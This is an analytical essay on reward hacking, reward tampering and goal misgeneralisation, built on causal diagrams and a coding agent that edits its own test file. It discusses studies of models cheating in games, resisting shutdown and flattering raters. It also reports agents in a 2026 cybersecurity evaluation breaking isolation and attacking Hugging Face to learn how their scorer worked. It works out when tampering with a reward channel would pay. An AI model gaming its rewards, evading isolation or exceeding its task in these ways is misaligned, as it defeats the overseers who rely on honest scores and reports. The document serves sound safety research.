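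In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted ways to cheat in text games, including a hidden file with the answer to Wordle. Once a model had cheated in a series of Wordle games, it almost always cheated again. The researchers treat this as evidence of deliberate exploitation, along with reasoning in which models acknowledged the rules before breaking them.

A model that cheats repeatedly is unlikely to be doing so by chance, but it could be doing so out of habit. Most models cheated more as the games became harder, which is stronger evidence of intent because it is what one would expect if they cheated in order to win. Roth and colleagues accept that a model may open a file out of curiosity, and that a weak model may trigger a bug by accident. A direct test would be to give the model the answer at the start and see whether it still opens the file.

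*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) calculates an agency score and an "intention quotient" for a recorded run, instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict. If agency is high enough, a high quotient counts as evidence of intention and a low one as evidence against it. When the results fall in between, the method generates similar counterfactual scenarios and averages the scores over all of them. Even then, there may not be enough evidence either way.

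Even clear evidence that a model intended an exploit doesn't show that its ultimate aim was bad. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* investigated an environment in which models had resisted being shut down, apparently to preserve themselves. The researchers concluded from Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning that it was misguidedly trying to finish what it saw as its main task. When they made clear in the prompt that allowing the shutdown took priority, the resistance stopped. By Ward and colleagues' definition, the model could still have intended to avoid shutdown as a means of finishing the task. UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute, similarly notes that a model might delete important material because its instructions conflict.

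### What the verdict depends on

The result can depend on which alternative the chosen action is compared with. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a philanthropist who values schools and clinics equally, at one unit each. One programme supports five schools and four clinics, another supports two schools and five clinics, and both have an overhead of one unit. He chooses the first, which is worth 8 units. If five schools were guaranteed, the second programme would be worth 9, so compared with that programme he intends only the schools. Compared with doing nothing, he intends both, because doing nothing would be worth only 5 if the schools were guaranteed and 4 if the clinics were, but 9 if both were.

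The verdict on the coding agent is steadier. If the alternative is hard-coding instead of solving, the agent still intends to alter a writable file, though in only 10% to 20% of cases, depending on how often the altered tests pass when the intact ones would have caught the hard-coded program. The verdict is less stable for a better programmer, whose honest attempts succeed 95% of the time. This agent intends to write a correct program under either alternative, but it intends to leave the tests intact only when the alternative is editing them, because hard-coding leaves them intact too. Investigators should therefore say which alternatives they used and why the agent could have taken them.

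The definition also fails when the alternative was already better than what the agent does. For example, an agent that always tries to solve the problem earns 0.6, but editing a writable file would earn 0.9 even with no outcomes guaranteed. The minimal set is then empty, so the definition implies that the agent intends nothing compared with editing. The same happens with the CoinRun agent that runs past coins if we use its reward as its utility, because seeking coins would earn more. For an agent with a wrongly generalised goal, the modeller has to use the learned goal as the utility or rely on the behavioural test.

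Ties can make that test misleading. The simplest experiment on the coding agent is to install the altered file before every task, but then solving, hard-coding and editing all earn 0.9. An indifferent agent might keep editing out of habit, and the experimenter would wrongly conclude that it had never intended the alteration. Ward and colleagues' theorem avoids this by assuming how the agent breaks ties. A real experiment should make the alternative to editing clearly better, as the promise to swap in the altered file after a failure does.

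Checking that a set is minimal soon becomes infeasible as the number of variables grows, since twenty variables already have more than a million subsets. Ward and colleagues' definition also requires minimal sets of circumstances. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner argue that an agent's utility usually depends on only a few outcomes, and that the check is manageable if the modeller limits the size of the sets. In the CoinRun test, Ward and colleagues checked only whether getting the coin was a sufficient reason by itself. A negative result does not rule out that the agent wanted the coin together with something else.

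The choice of variables also matters. In a version of the trolley problem, an agent diverts a runaway trolley onto a loop of track, where it hits and kills one person and stops before reaching five others. The agent intends the collision but not the death if the model has a separate variable for each, but intends the death as well if one variable covers both. Likewise, in the coding case, the agent would intend the broken program if a single variable recorded both the program and the test file.

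Whether an agent intended an exploit depends partly on its beliefs, which are hard to determine. Ward and colleagues discuss a man who sets out to murder his uncle, loses control of his car on the way and kills a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. He doesn't intend that death because he doesn't know the pedestrian is his uncle. Similarly, a coding agent that doesn't know the test file determines its reward can't intend to get reward by altering it, whatever the objective diagram shows.

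Asking the model what it believed may not help. In one result from *Why Did My Model Do That?*, Kimi K2 Thinking had read a file containing a secret number. It called this legitimate 80% of the time when the researchers asked in a continuation of the same run, but never when they showed it the complete run from outside. The post calls this rationalisation. A commenter who highlights the result suggests instead that the model has no fixed view, in which case there may be no single set of beliefs for the subjective definition to use.

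The behavioural test is unreliable for frozen policies, which can respond only to what they observe. The coding agent sees the file's permission but not its contents. If somebody secretly installed the altered file, the agent would still edit it, and the alteration would count as unintended under the test. But if the designers retrained the agent with the altered file already installed whenever an honest attempt would fail, it would learn to try to solve the problem instead of editing the file. Training therefore favoured editing because it altered the file, even though the frozen policy can't adjust when the alteration is already in place.

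*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) avoids the difficulty by assessing the intention behind a system's design. An outcome counts as intentional if the algorithm was structured in order to cause it. This works for a system built to deceive, but it would give a misleading answer for the coding agent, whose designers never wanted it to alter the tests. For a frozen system, the behavioural test is most informative when the system receives the guarantee as an observation. Investigators can then retrain a copy to learn whether training also selected for the outcome.

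## How the label changes when the reward boundary moves

Investigators may agree that a coding agent deliberately edited its test file and earned reward by doing so, but still disagree about what kind of failure this was. This is often because they draw the reward boundary in different places. The reward boundary separates the process that produces the reward from the rest of the environment.

### One edit, four diagrams

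Suppose we change one detail of a task in the coding case where the test file is writable, so that the intact tests now reject every hard-coded program. The reward then equals the designers' value as long as nobody alters the file. An honest attempt earns 0.6 on average and is worth 0.6 to the designers. Editing the file leaves a broken program that the altered tests accept with probability 0.9, so the edit earns 0.9 on average and is worth 0.

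One modeller draws the test file as part of the environment. The state is then the pair (W, T), where W is the program and T is the test file, and a fixed function R̄(W, T) gives the reward. This function gives a high reward to a broken program with a lenient test file, a state the designers dislike. The agent reached that state by editing the test file, so the edit is specification gaming.

Another modeller draws the file as a parameter of the reward function, R(W; T), so the edit changes the function itself. If the designers relied on the agent to leave the tests alone, the edit is reward function tampering.

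Someone else may point out that the reward comes from a test runner, which never changes and gives a reward of 1 whenever it receives a report without failures. The test file helps to produce this report, so O = O(W; T) and the reward is R(O). Everitt and colleagues use "input tampering" to mean pushing the relationship between the task and the reward input outside its intended range. We can calculate that relationship here. With intact tests, replacing a correct program with a broken one lowers the chance of a clean report from 1 to 0. With altered tests, the chance is 0.9 for both programs. The report then carries no information about whether the program is correct, so editing the tests is input tampering.

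The remaining diagram covers training as well as deployment. Every file is read-only in training, and some become writable after release. One policy always tries to solve the problem, while another does so only when it can't edit the tests. Both earn 0.6 throughout training, and the reward is always correct. If training happens to produce the second policy, the agent can still program after release but competently pursues a different goal, which Shah and colleagues would call goal misgeneralisation.

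| Where the modeller puts the test file | Formula for the reward | Label for the edit | Average reward | Designer's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the environment | R̄(W, T) | specification gaming | 0.9 | 0 |
| In the reward function | R(W; T) | reward function tampering | 0.9 | 0 |
| In the process that supplies the reward input | R(O), where O = O(W; T) | input tampering | 0.9 | 0 |
| In any of these places, but out of the agent's reach until after training | any of these | goal misgeneralisation | 0.9 | 0 |

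The numbers stay the same because the formulas only group the steps differently. In every row, an altered file runs on a broken program and passes it nine times in ten.

Gaming, function tampering and input tampering are competing labels because they describe one system at one moment. Goal misgeneralisation can be true alongside any of them. Whether it applies depends partly on whether the agent ever had a writable file in training, which people can look up, and partly on where the reward boundary is drawn. Langosco and colleagues use the term only if the agent does badly on its training reward after the shift. If the training reward is whatever the runner returns, the editing agent scores 0.9, which is better than honest work, so it has not misgeneralised. If the training reward is the verdict of the original tests, the agent scores 0, so it has misgeneralised.

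### Why the same facts allow several diagrams

Kenton and colleagues accept that whether a variable is a decision, a utility or a chance variable depends on which other variables the modeller includes. Their example has three variables: the blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer itself, and whether its readings are correct. In a model with all three, the designer would change the blueprint if people measured temperature on another scale, so the blueprint is a decision and correct readings are the utility. If the modeller leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision. Leaving out the readings instead makes it seem that the designer wants a particular kind of thermometer for its own sake.

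These modellers are all correct because they are describing different things. In the full diagram, the thermometer's mechanism node represents how a thermometer depends on its blueprint. Once the blueprint is removed, the node represents the overall distribution of thermometers. Similarly, the test file is a chance variable in a diagram that includes both the agent's action and the reward, but it would look like a decision if the modeller left out the action.

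Fixing the list of variables would still not determine where the reward boundary lies. Kenton and colleagues' procedure has no label for "part of the reward process". It labels the test file a chance variable whether the modeller calls it environment, parameter or input. The modeller adds the boundary to the diagram separately, and no experiment in the procedure tests it.

The label depends partly on the designers' assumptions. Two companies might run identical agents on identical files, but the first asks its agent to update outdated tests, while the second expects its agent to leave the tests alone. If both agents rewrite a test so that it accepts broken programs, the second company's agent has tampered with the reward function, while the first company's agent may only have exploited a badly worded assignment.

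A coarse diagram can also hide the reward process. If the program and the test file share one variable called "the submission", the diagram has no reward function for the agent to alter, and the edit can only appear as gaming. Merging two agents into one can hide a boundary in the same way. In Kenton and colleagues' detailed diagram of an actor and a critic, the actor's utility is the critic's prediction, so the critic serves as the actor's reward process. An action that overwrote the critic's stored predictions would count as tampering. If the modeller merges the two into one agent that maximises the environment's reward, the same action looks like an agent damaging its own judgement. Everitt and colleagues note that people often consider the reward process part of the agent, and they connect tampering to the broader problem of agents that are part of the environment they act on.

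The boundary can shift even within a single text. The introduction to the revised tampering paper excludes gaming from reward tampering, but the paper later counts input tampering as gaming, and each statement makes sense under a different diagram.

### Is the reward or the environment to blame?

A forum post, *My preferred framings for reward misspecification and goal misgeneralisation*, finds the same ambiguity in a well-known game of hide-and-seek. The hiding team used a glitch to throw out a ramp the seekers needed, and received reward for it. People usually blame this on a badly specified reward, because a better reward function could have penalised the trick. The post points out that one could equally blame the training environment's broken physics. It recommends listing every fault in the reward function, the environment and the learning algorithm instead of choosing one category.

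The post then applies this approach to CoinRun and suggests that extra reward for speed might have helped the agent learn the right goal. This seems unlikely, because an agent that ran to the end would have earned the same bonus in training as one that pursued the coin. A list of root causes is only useful if someone checks that changing each item would have changed the result.

A commenter under the post defends the categories because people also use them to plan, by dividing AI safety into parts that would solve the whole problem if each were solved. A list of root causes doesn't divide the problem this way. That is a fair point, but such a plan needs a boundary that everyone has agreed on beforehand. Otherwise the reward function team may treat the test file as part of the environment, while the environment team treats it as part of the reward, and neither protects it.

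### Is reward tampering a misgeneralised goal?

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, describe reward tampering as a kind of goal misgeneralisation. They assume that people watch the agent closely in training, so it never gets a chance to tamper. The agent may later work out that its past rewards all came from a particular mechanism, and that controlling it would bring far more reward than doing what people ask.

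Everitt and colleagues instead treat tampering as a problem of outer alignment, which concerns the objective of the training process. They distinguish this from inner alignment, which concerns the objective of the trained model, and say their work is solely about outer alignment. Much of this disagreement comes from different assumptions about training. Everitt and colleagues model an agent that keeps learning in the environment where its reward is computed, so rewards can reinforce tampering. Bengio and colleagues' agent first gets the chance to tamper after training, as in the diagram where files become writable only after release.

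Bengio and colleagues describe tampering as misgeneralisation, which suggests a mistake, but they also call it the "uniquely *correct*" way for the agent to generalise. These claims are compatible because they use different standards. Tampering is wrong relative to what the designers wanted the agent to learn, but correct relative to the reward signal because it produces the most reward. In reinforcement learning theory, these standards don't diverge because the reward mechanism is outside the agent's environment. In practice, as Bengio and colleagues point out, the computer that stores the reward is in the same world as a general-purpose agent.

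They compare such an agent to a bear cub whose trainer rewards it with fish for doing tricks. Once the bear is strong enough, it can take the fish. The analogy explains the danger well, but it assumes that the agent already wants reward. A bear wants fish before anyone trains it, whereas an untrained neural network has no goal of increasing a number in a computer's memory. Training might give it that goal, or it might give it the goal of doing the tricks. Bengio and colleagues hold that a trained agent goes on acting to maximise the reward it anticipates, even if no reward ever arrives in deployment. The sphere-follower did not behave this way, since it carried on even as its reward fell. Their conclusion is sound for an agent that plans to maximise reward, but whether training produces such an agent is a separate question.

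### Can an agent learn where the reward comes from?

Bengio and colleagues rely on an argument from *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) about an idealised agent that has to learn its goal from what it observes. If people send a large reward when they are satisfied with something about the world, the agent may conclude that sending the reward is what satisfied them. According to Cohen and colleagues, no observation can refute this conclusion.

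In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen describes a hypothetical magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. The box removes the problem of measuring what we care about, but we would still have to get the number to the agent, perhaps by pointing a camera at the box and running software that reads the digits. The agent then has at least two explanations of its reward, which might follow the number on the box or whatever the camera sees. The two are always equal while the camera is working properly.

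Bayes' rule shows why more data does not help. For any two hypotheses about the reward,

P(channel | data) / P(world | data) = P(channel) / P(world) × P(data | channel) / P(data | world).

In the coding case, the "world" hypothesis is that reward depends on whether the program is correct, and the "channel" hypothesis is that reward depends on the number the test runner stores. If the tests are thorough and nobody can alter them, both hypotheses predict every reward equally well. The last ratio is then 1, so after a million tasks the agent is as unsure as it was at the start.

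Much like the modeller, the agent now has several causal diagrams that fit everything it has seen but predict different results from an intervention. The agent could intervene to find out what happens, which the modeller could not do.

Suppose the agent assigns probability p to the channel hypothesis, and a test file becomes writable. An honest attempt earns 0.6 on average under either hypothesis. Editing the file earns 0.9 on average if the channel hypothesis is true and 0 if the world hypothesis is true. With one task left, editing has the higher expected reward only if p is greater than 2/3. With many tasks left, the agent can edit once as a test. If it gets the reward, that rules out the world hypothesis, and the agent can edit every later file. If it doesn't, it can return to honest work. Compared with honest work throughout, this plan changes the expected reward by 0.9p − 0.6 in the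 first task and by 0.27p in each later one.

| Initial probability of the channel hypothesis | Number of tasks needed for the experiment to pay |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 20 |
| 0.01 | 220 |

Even an agent that is nearly sure its reward tracks real success may therefore gain by checking. The experiment can refute the world hypothesis but not the channel hypothesis, because any reward the agent receives has come through the channel.

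The argument assumes that the agent chooses its actions to maximise expected reward over a long period. The agent must also be able to consider the channel hypothesis and must start out giving it more than a negligible probability. It also needs some way to intervene, and the experiment must not lose it much expected reward. In the coding case, that last condition means that nobody restores the file or shuts the agent down after the first edit.

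An earlier version of the argument states its assumption about starting beliefs explicitly. In *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) discuss AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its environment. One of these is that its reward depends on which key someone presses on a certain computer. Since this is true, they expect it to dominate the agent's beliefs eventually. If some policy would then let AIXI take over the world and secure maximum reward, AIXI would find and follow it. The 2022 argument assumes less, because it only requires the channel hypothesis to remain plausible. But no real system considers every computable hypothesis, and a learner with a narrower range might never consider the channel hypothesis.

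The most common reply is that trained systems don't aim for reward. Cohen's interviewers raise it, along with a comparison to evolution. Natural selection favoured people who had many children, yet people use contraception, so selecting for something need not produce minds that want it. CoinRun is more direct evidence, because its agents learned to head right rather than for the coin. These examples narrow the range of systems the argument covers, but they don't show a fault in its logic. A system that learns to predict reward and then searches for actions that increase the prediction still fits the argument's assumptions.

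Another possible reply is that a learning algorithm could favour the world hypothesis. All learning algorithms have biases of this kind, perhaps towards simpler goals, but it isn't obvious whether "the program works" or "the runner stored a 1" is simpler for a network to represent. Designers could also build in the preference. Everitt and colleagues make a similar point about agents that learn the intended reward function from what users tell them. Such an agent needs a rule for how the users' data relates to their true wishes. It cannot learn this rule from the data, because it never observes the wishes. The designers therefore have to specify the rule, which in effect tells the agent where the boundary is.

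The time horizon also matters. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter design an agent that cares only about reward in the current episode, and place it in a sealed room with a human operator. The episode ends when the operator leaves. By the time the agent's actions can affect the outside world, it has already received all the reward it cares about, so it has no reason to seek power outside the room. This makes it less important whether reward tracks the world or the channel, but it doesn't settle the question, and the agent can still affect the operator and the keyboard inside the room.

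In an article for The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter conclude that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning agent would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival. That conclusion requires an agent that not only cannot tell the reward signal from what it is meant to represent, but can also defeat everyone who would try to stop it from controlling its reward. Bengio and colleagues call the assumptions under which tampering is optimal "mild". Those assumptions are reasonable for the idealised agent, but it is a strong assumption that training produces a long-term reward maximiser.

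### Ways to fix the boundary

If neither the diagram nor the data determines the boundary, people have to choose a rule for drawing it. One option is to count whatever the agent is not permitted to change as the reward process. An administrator can look up these permissions, and they exist before the agent does anything. Everitt and colleagues doubt that isolating or encrypting the reward process will keep working as agents become more capable, since a capable agent may get around most defences. This is an objection to using permissions as protection, and permissions still define the boundary even if the agent gets around them.

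Classifying failures by permissions has other faults. In the coding case, half of the test files are writable, so the same kind of file would count as part of the reward process in one task and part of the environment in the next. A company could change a failure's label from tampering to gaming just by granting its agent more access. Permissions also don't cover cameras or human raters.

Another option is to include in the reward function whatever stays the same across episodes. This follows Kenton and colleagues' use of repeated episodes to separate mechanisms from ordinary variables. The reward function would then include the test runner but not a test file that someone writes for each new task.

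The rule is hard to apply if many tasks share one test file and the agent's edits persist. The file then looks like a mechanism, but the agent's action changes it, so the graph needs an arrow from an ordinary variable into a mechanism. Kenton and colleagues' algorithm treats a graph with such an arrow as an error. The modeller can avoid this by drawing each episode separately, with its own copy of the file, but then the file is no longer constant. Whether an edit counts as tampering may therefore depend on whether someone restores the file afterward.

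The designers could instead write down their assumptions before training. Suppose their record says that the agent may add tests but may not weaken or remove any. The three rules then give these answers to the question of whether an act is tampering:

| Act | By permissions | By what stays constant | By the written record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakens a writable test file, which the company restores before the next task | no | no | yes |
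| Weakens a writable test file that later tasks also use | no | yes | yes |
| Adds a sound test to a file that later tasks also use | no | yes | no |
| Uses a bug to overwrite the protected test runner | yes | yes | not covered |

The written record works best for the test file, and it fits the definitions of tampering, which already refer to the designers' assumptions. Everitt and colleagues allow these assumptions to be implicit, which causes much of the trouble because people can adjust an implicit assumption after seeing what the agent did.

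A record should use measurable terms. For example, the designers could keep a collection of broken programs and check after each run that the test file still rejects them all. The record also needs a rule for acts that nobody foresaw, such as the attack on the test runner. In such cases, the designers should report that the record did not cover the act and extend the record before the next training run. A company could still write its record so narrowly that hardly anything counted as tampering, but outsiders who read the record would be able to see that.

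### What stays true in every diagram

Several facts about the edited test file are the same wherever the reward boundary is drawn. When the file is writable, editing it earns 0.3 more reward than an honest attempt and lowers the designers' value by 0.6. If somebody restores the original tests before the runner starts, the reward for editing falls from 0.9 to 0. The agent has no control incentive on the designers' value. Whether the training logs contain a task with a writable file also doesn't depend on the boundary.

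A diagram without a node for the test file can't show what happens when somebody restores the tests, but it is still consistent with what happens. By contrast, the statements "the reward was correct in training", "the reward function was flawed" and "the agent did well on its training reward" can all change from true to false when the reward boundary moves. People who disagree about one of these statements should first check whether they mean the same thing by "the reward".

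The statements that don't change also guide repairs better than the label does. Designers who choose the label "goal misgeneralisation" might add training tasks with writable files. If the runner uses whatever file it finds, editing earns 0.9 in those tasks and an honest attempt earns 0.6, so training on them would teach the agent to edit. If the runner first restores the original tests, editing earns 0, and the same tasks would teach the agent to leave the file alone.

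## Drawing the diagram for a language model trained by reinforcement

A modeller must choose what counts as one decision before placing the reward boundary for a language model. The model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes each token from all the text before it. Tokens make up messages, some of which are commands that a computer carries out. A long task can take hundreds of messages.

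### A token, a message or a whole task

Suppose the coding agent is a language model and its test file is writable. If the diagram treats the whole task as one decision, the earlier analysis applies unchanged, but the diagram cannot show when the agent turned to the test file. With a decision for each message, the diagram can show what the agent knew at each step, for example that its program had just failed a trial run when it opened the file. A decision for each token makes the diagram larger but adds little else. Changing one letter of the file's name would make the editing command fail, so the agent has a control incentive on almost every letter it types, whether it is editing the test file or saving an honest program. A message is usually the best unit because it is the smallest one that affects anything outside the model.

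Kenton and colleagues point out that the level of detail in a diagram may affect whether their method finds an agent. Giving every variable its own mechanism node is also awkward for a language model. The model uses the same weights for every message, so training that changes how it reacts to a failed test can also change how it replies to a customer. All the messages in the diagram should therefore share one policy node, just as the training and deployment copies do when a modeller draws a distribution shift.

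### What the training algorithm compares

Some training algorithms give credit to whole attempts and others to single steps. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested whether this difference matters. They turned DeepMind's AI safety gridworlds into text games, in which a language model sees a map made of characters and a list of possible moves, but no description of the goal or the reward. In five of the nine games, the observed reward differs from a hidden score that measures what the designers want.

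They first tried four models with no training on the games, including OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and two versions of Qwen3-235B. These are some of the averages over 100 episodes:

| Game | Model | Observed reward | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor | GPT-5-mini | 28.1 | 13.4 |
| Tomato Watering | GPT-5-mini | 13.3 | 3.4 |
| Tomato Watering | Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Boat Race | GPT-5-mini | 9.4 | 12.7 |
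| Boat Race | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 24.1 | 48.4 |
| Safe Interruptibility | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | −1.6 | 41.3 |

In Absent Supervisor, taking a shortcut lowers the observed reward only when a supervisor is present, and the models took it either way. In Tomato Watering, GPT-5-mini's gap between observed reward and hidden score is what we would expect if it used the bucket that makes every tomato look watered. A good hidden score can be an accident. In Safe Interruptibility, the agent scores well if it does not resist a tile that can shut it down, and Qwen3-235B-Thinking walked straight onto the tile because it mistook the tile for an object to collect.

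These results are hard to label, because a model that doesn't know the goal may simply be confused. When Çağatan and Zhao told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps in Boat Race, its hidden score rose from −9.1 to 22.0, more than halfway to the 48.4 that the Thinking version reached without that instruction. They conclude that the prompt is not the main cause of the gap, but it seems to account for a large part of the gap for this model.

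The training results are easier to interpret. Çağatan and Zhao trained four smaller Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on four of the games. Before training, the models scored near the bottom and had no comparable gap between observed reward and hidden score. After training on Absent Supervisor, two of the three runs with the 7-billion-parameter model had an observed reward of about 25 and a hidden score of about 10. The largest model reached an observed reward of about 40 and a hidden score of about 25, though the researchers cut its training short to save money.

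In Boat Race, the models learned to step back and forth over a single arrow tile. This earned the two larger ones an observed reward of about 22, close to the 24.1 that Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned by driving laps, but a hidden score near 0. Switching to laps would therefore have raised the observed reward only slightly, and the models kept the strategy they found first.

The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model play the same game several times (four in this study) and makes the attempts that score above the group's average more likely. This can reinforce the wrong behavior even when the reward is correct. In Island Navigation, the agent loses a point for every step, and the episode ends when it reaches the goal or enters the water. Suppose that in three attempts the agent wanders for 50 steps and scores −50, while in the fourth it walks into the water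 after 5 steps and scores −5 (these numbers are invented). The group's average is −38.75, so training reinforces walking into the water. Reaching the goal would have scored about 45, but the agent never did so in these four attempts.

The smaller models did learn to head for the water. The incentive tests could not have predicted this, because they determine what every optimal policy would do. The failure also fits none of the report's three categories, because the reward is correct, the agent does not interfere with it, and the agent fails in training, before it meets any new situation.

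GiGPO, an algorithm that gives credit to single steps by comparing different moves made from the same position, led to the same behaviour in Absent Supervisor and Island Navigation. Neither algorithm can reinforce the safe path if no attempt takes it. Prompts that encouraged exploration delayed the shortcut in Absent Supervisor but didn't prevent it, and showing the models their last ten steps instead of two made no difference. Anyone using a diagram to predict the result of training should therefore also consider which policies the model is likely to try.

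### A program, a learned model or a person as the grader

A program is the easiest grader to draw because the modeller can look up which variables it receives. It usually checks only a result, such as a final answer. Wang and colleagues point out that a valid proof and a made-up argument can therefore receive the same score. In the diagram, the only path from the model's reasoning to the reward goes through the answer.

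Many companies instead fit a reward model to human judgements. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. The reward model learns a score r for each answer such that

P(raters prefer a to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(b) − r(a))).

Training then adjusts the language model to raise its expected score minus a penalty, scaled by β, for moving away from the original model. The best policy under this objective multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's score, and rescales the results so that they sum to 1.

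Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model flatters the user in half of its answers and is blunt in the other half, and that β is 0.1:

| How often raters prefer the flattering answer | Its lead in the reward model | How often the trained model flatters |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 98.3% |
| 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 30% | −0.85 | 0.02% |

When a modest majority of raters prefer one kind of answer, training makes the policy give it almost every time. The example also shows why a plain diagram is unreliable here. The diagram has arrows from the answer to both the reward and the user's opinion of the model, but none from that opinion to the reward, because the reward model takes only text as input. The diagram therefore rules out a control incentive on the user's opinion.

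But if people became harder to flatter, a newly fitted reward model would score the answers differently, and the retrained language model would stop flattering. The reward mechanism therefore has an incoming arrow, as it does for the recommender fitted to past clicks. So the missing control incentive is poor evidence that the language model isn't trying to please people.

The arrow into the reward mechanism can also start at another AI system. In Everitt and colleagues' account of reward modelling, previously trained agents may help produce the feedback, and their policies then affect the reward too. If the company collects new ratings on the current model's answers and refits the reward model, the arrows between the policy and the reward mechanism form a loop.

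Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, use a causal graph to improve the reward model. In their graph, the hidden causes of a response are the intent behind the prompt and artefacts unrelated to the prompt, such as length or flattery. They want the reward to depend more on intent. To measure intent, they trained a decoder to reconstruct the prompt from the response, reasoning that this is easier when the response addresses the prompt. They then used the reconstruction error when training the reward model.

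The decoder ranked an original response above a restyled version of it in 87.7% of cases. Using it raised the larger reward model's accuracy on a standard benchmark from 83.2% to 86.8%. But the decoder did no better than chance at telling responses people had chosen from those they had rejected, so it measures relevance, not quality. A refusal to answer a dangerous question can also look off-topic, and the researchers had to switch the signal off in such cases. Their method weakens one route for gaming, but the reward model still depends on human raters, so the arrow into its mechanism remains.

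### What correct feedback can leave open

Friedl and colleagues draw the person who grades the answers as a separate node, between the agent's answer and the agent's utility. This evaluator rewards answers that match the evaluator's own best guess. They study eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of training an AI system to report its beliefs honestly, including beliefs about things its questioners can't check. They call an answer honest if it gives the value the agent considers most probable, even if that value is false.

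In one example from Friedl and colleagues, an agent labels code as correct or incorrect, and a human engineer provides the feedback. The engineer is always right during training, but the agent later meets code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice. A capable honest agent reports these faults. Another possible agent, which they call an evaluation simulator, predicts what the engineer would say and labels the code as correct. Both agents earn full reward throughout training.

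Friedl and colleagues prove two theorems about this choice, both for agents that find an optimal policy under every distribution in question. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that an agent can learn to predict, every such agent is an evaluation simulator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that is equally likely to select any capable agent may still produce the simulator.

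The second result holds because the simulator and the honest agent do equally well in training, so a method with no preference between them could return either. The theorem rules out a guarantee of honesty, but it doesn't establish how likely the simulator is. It also doesn't cover methods that prefer some capable agents to others. Real algorithms do have such preferences, though these may not favour honesty. Designers could also try to add such a preference by examining the model's internals, and Friedl and colleagues suggest research on feedback of that sort. They also assume that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables, which may not be true of a very capable system.

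Under their definition of goal misgeneralisation, an agent misgeneralises if it is capable at the training objective in training, but elsewhere competently pursues a different objective and does very badly on the original one. If the training objective is the engineer's approval, the simulator never misgeneralises, because it keeps earning full reward. The honest agent loses reward whenever it contradicts the engineer, so it counts as misgeneralising if subtle faults are common enough. To get the intended result, where the simulator misgeneralises and the honest agent doesn't, the modeller has to treat correct labels as the objective, which again depends on where the reward boundary lies.

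### How a reward flaw can spread

A model may carry what it learned from a flawed reward into situations where that reward plays no part. Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) found that models which learned to hack rewards in production training environments also misbehaved more widely, though less so when the training framed the hacking as permitted. Wang and colleagues propose that this kind of spread happens because the model learns to treat the evaluator as separate from the task. They connect this to models that hide their intentions or pretend to share their trainers' values, sometimes even after further safety training.

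In the two-phase diagram, the spread is a causal chain from the flaw in the reward mechanism, through the shared policy node, to behaviour in new situations. The model's behaviour in training is specification gaming or reward tampering, depending on what it exploits. Its later behaviour may also count as goal misgeneralisation under Friedl and colleagues' definition, but not under Shah and colleagues', which requires the reward to have been correct in training. Fixing the reward before training would prevent both failures.

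It is less obvious why permission should matter, since it leaves the reward unchanged. Suppose every test file in the coding agent's training is writable, and compare two policies:

| Policy | Average reward if prompts forbid editing | Average reward if prompts permit editing |
|---|---|---|
| Always edit the tests | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Edit the tests only with permission, and otherwise try to solve the problem | 0.6 | 0.9 |

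If the prompts forbid editing tests, training selects against the policy that respects the prompt. If they permit it, that policy earns the same reward as one that ignores the prompt, so the model can learn to edit tests without also learning to ignore what people tell it. This is one plausible reason why permission reduces the spread. It would also explain why permission can't be relied on to stop the spread, since the reward doesn't favour the policy that respects the prompt.

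### A model that adapts without training

A language model's weights usually stay fixed after training, but its behaviour still depends on what it reads. Friedl and colleagues' weather reporter, for example, might learn that a wind gauge has jammed and always shows no wind. A capable system would stop repeating the reading and infer the wind from its other measurements. Kenton and colleagues note that humans are easy to test for agency because an experimenter can tell them in ordinary language that their actions now have different consequences. Language models are easy to test for the same reason.

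It is simpler to draw such a message as an observation if the aim is to predict a single run, because one fixed policy then covers every message the model might receive. To find out what the model is pursuing, it makes more sense to treat the messages as changes to the mechanisms and see whether the model adapts.

In July 2026, agents changed their behaviour greatly within a few days of an evaluation, largely because of what they read. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents tasks from ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although they recognised that this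 was outside their assigned tasks.

Each task required the agent to exploit a specific weakness in a piece of software, but the benchmark's developers estimate that this is impossible for 30% to 40% of the targets. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to get a passing score anyway. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers.

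The agents had already found the answers by an unintended route. They believed, based on the benchmark's paper, that the scorer would check their transcripts and reject any answer found that way. As METR understands it, OpenAI never used this check, so the agents could have passed by submitting those answers.

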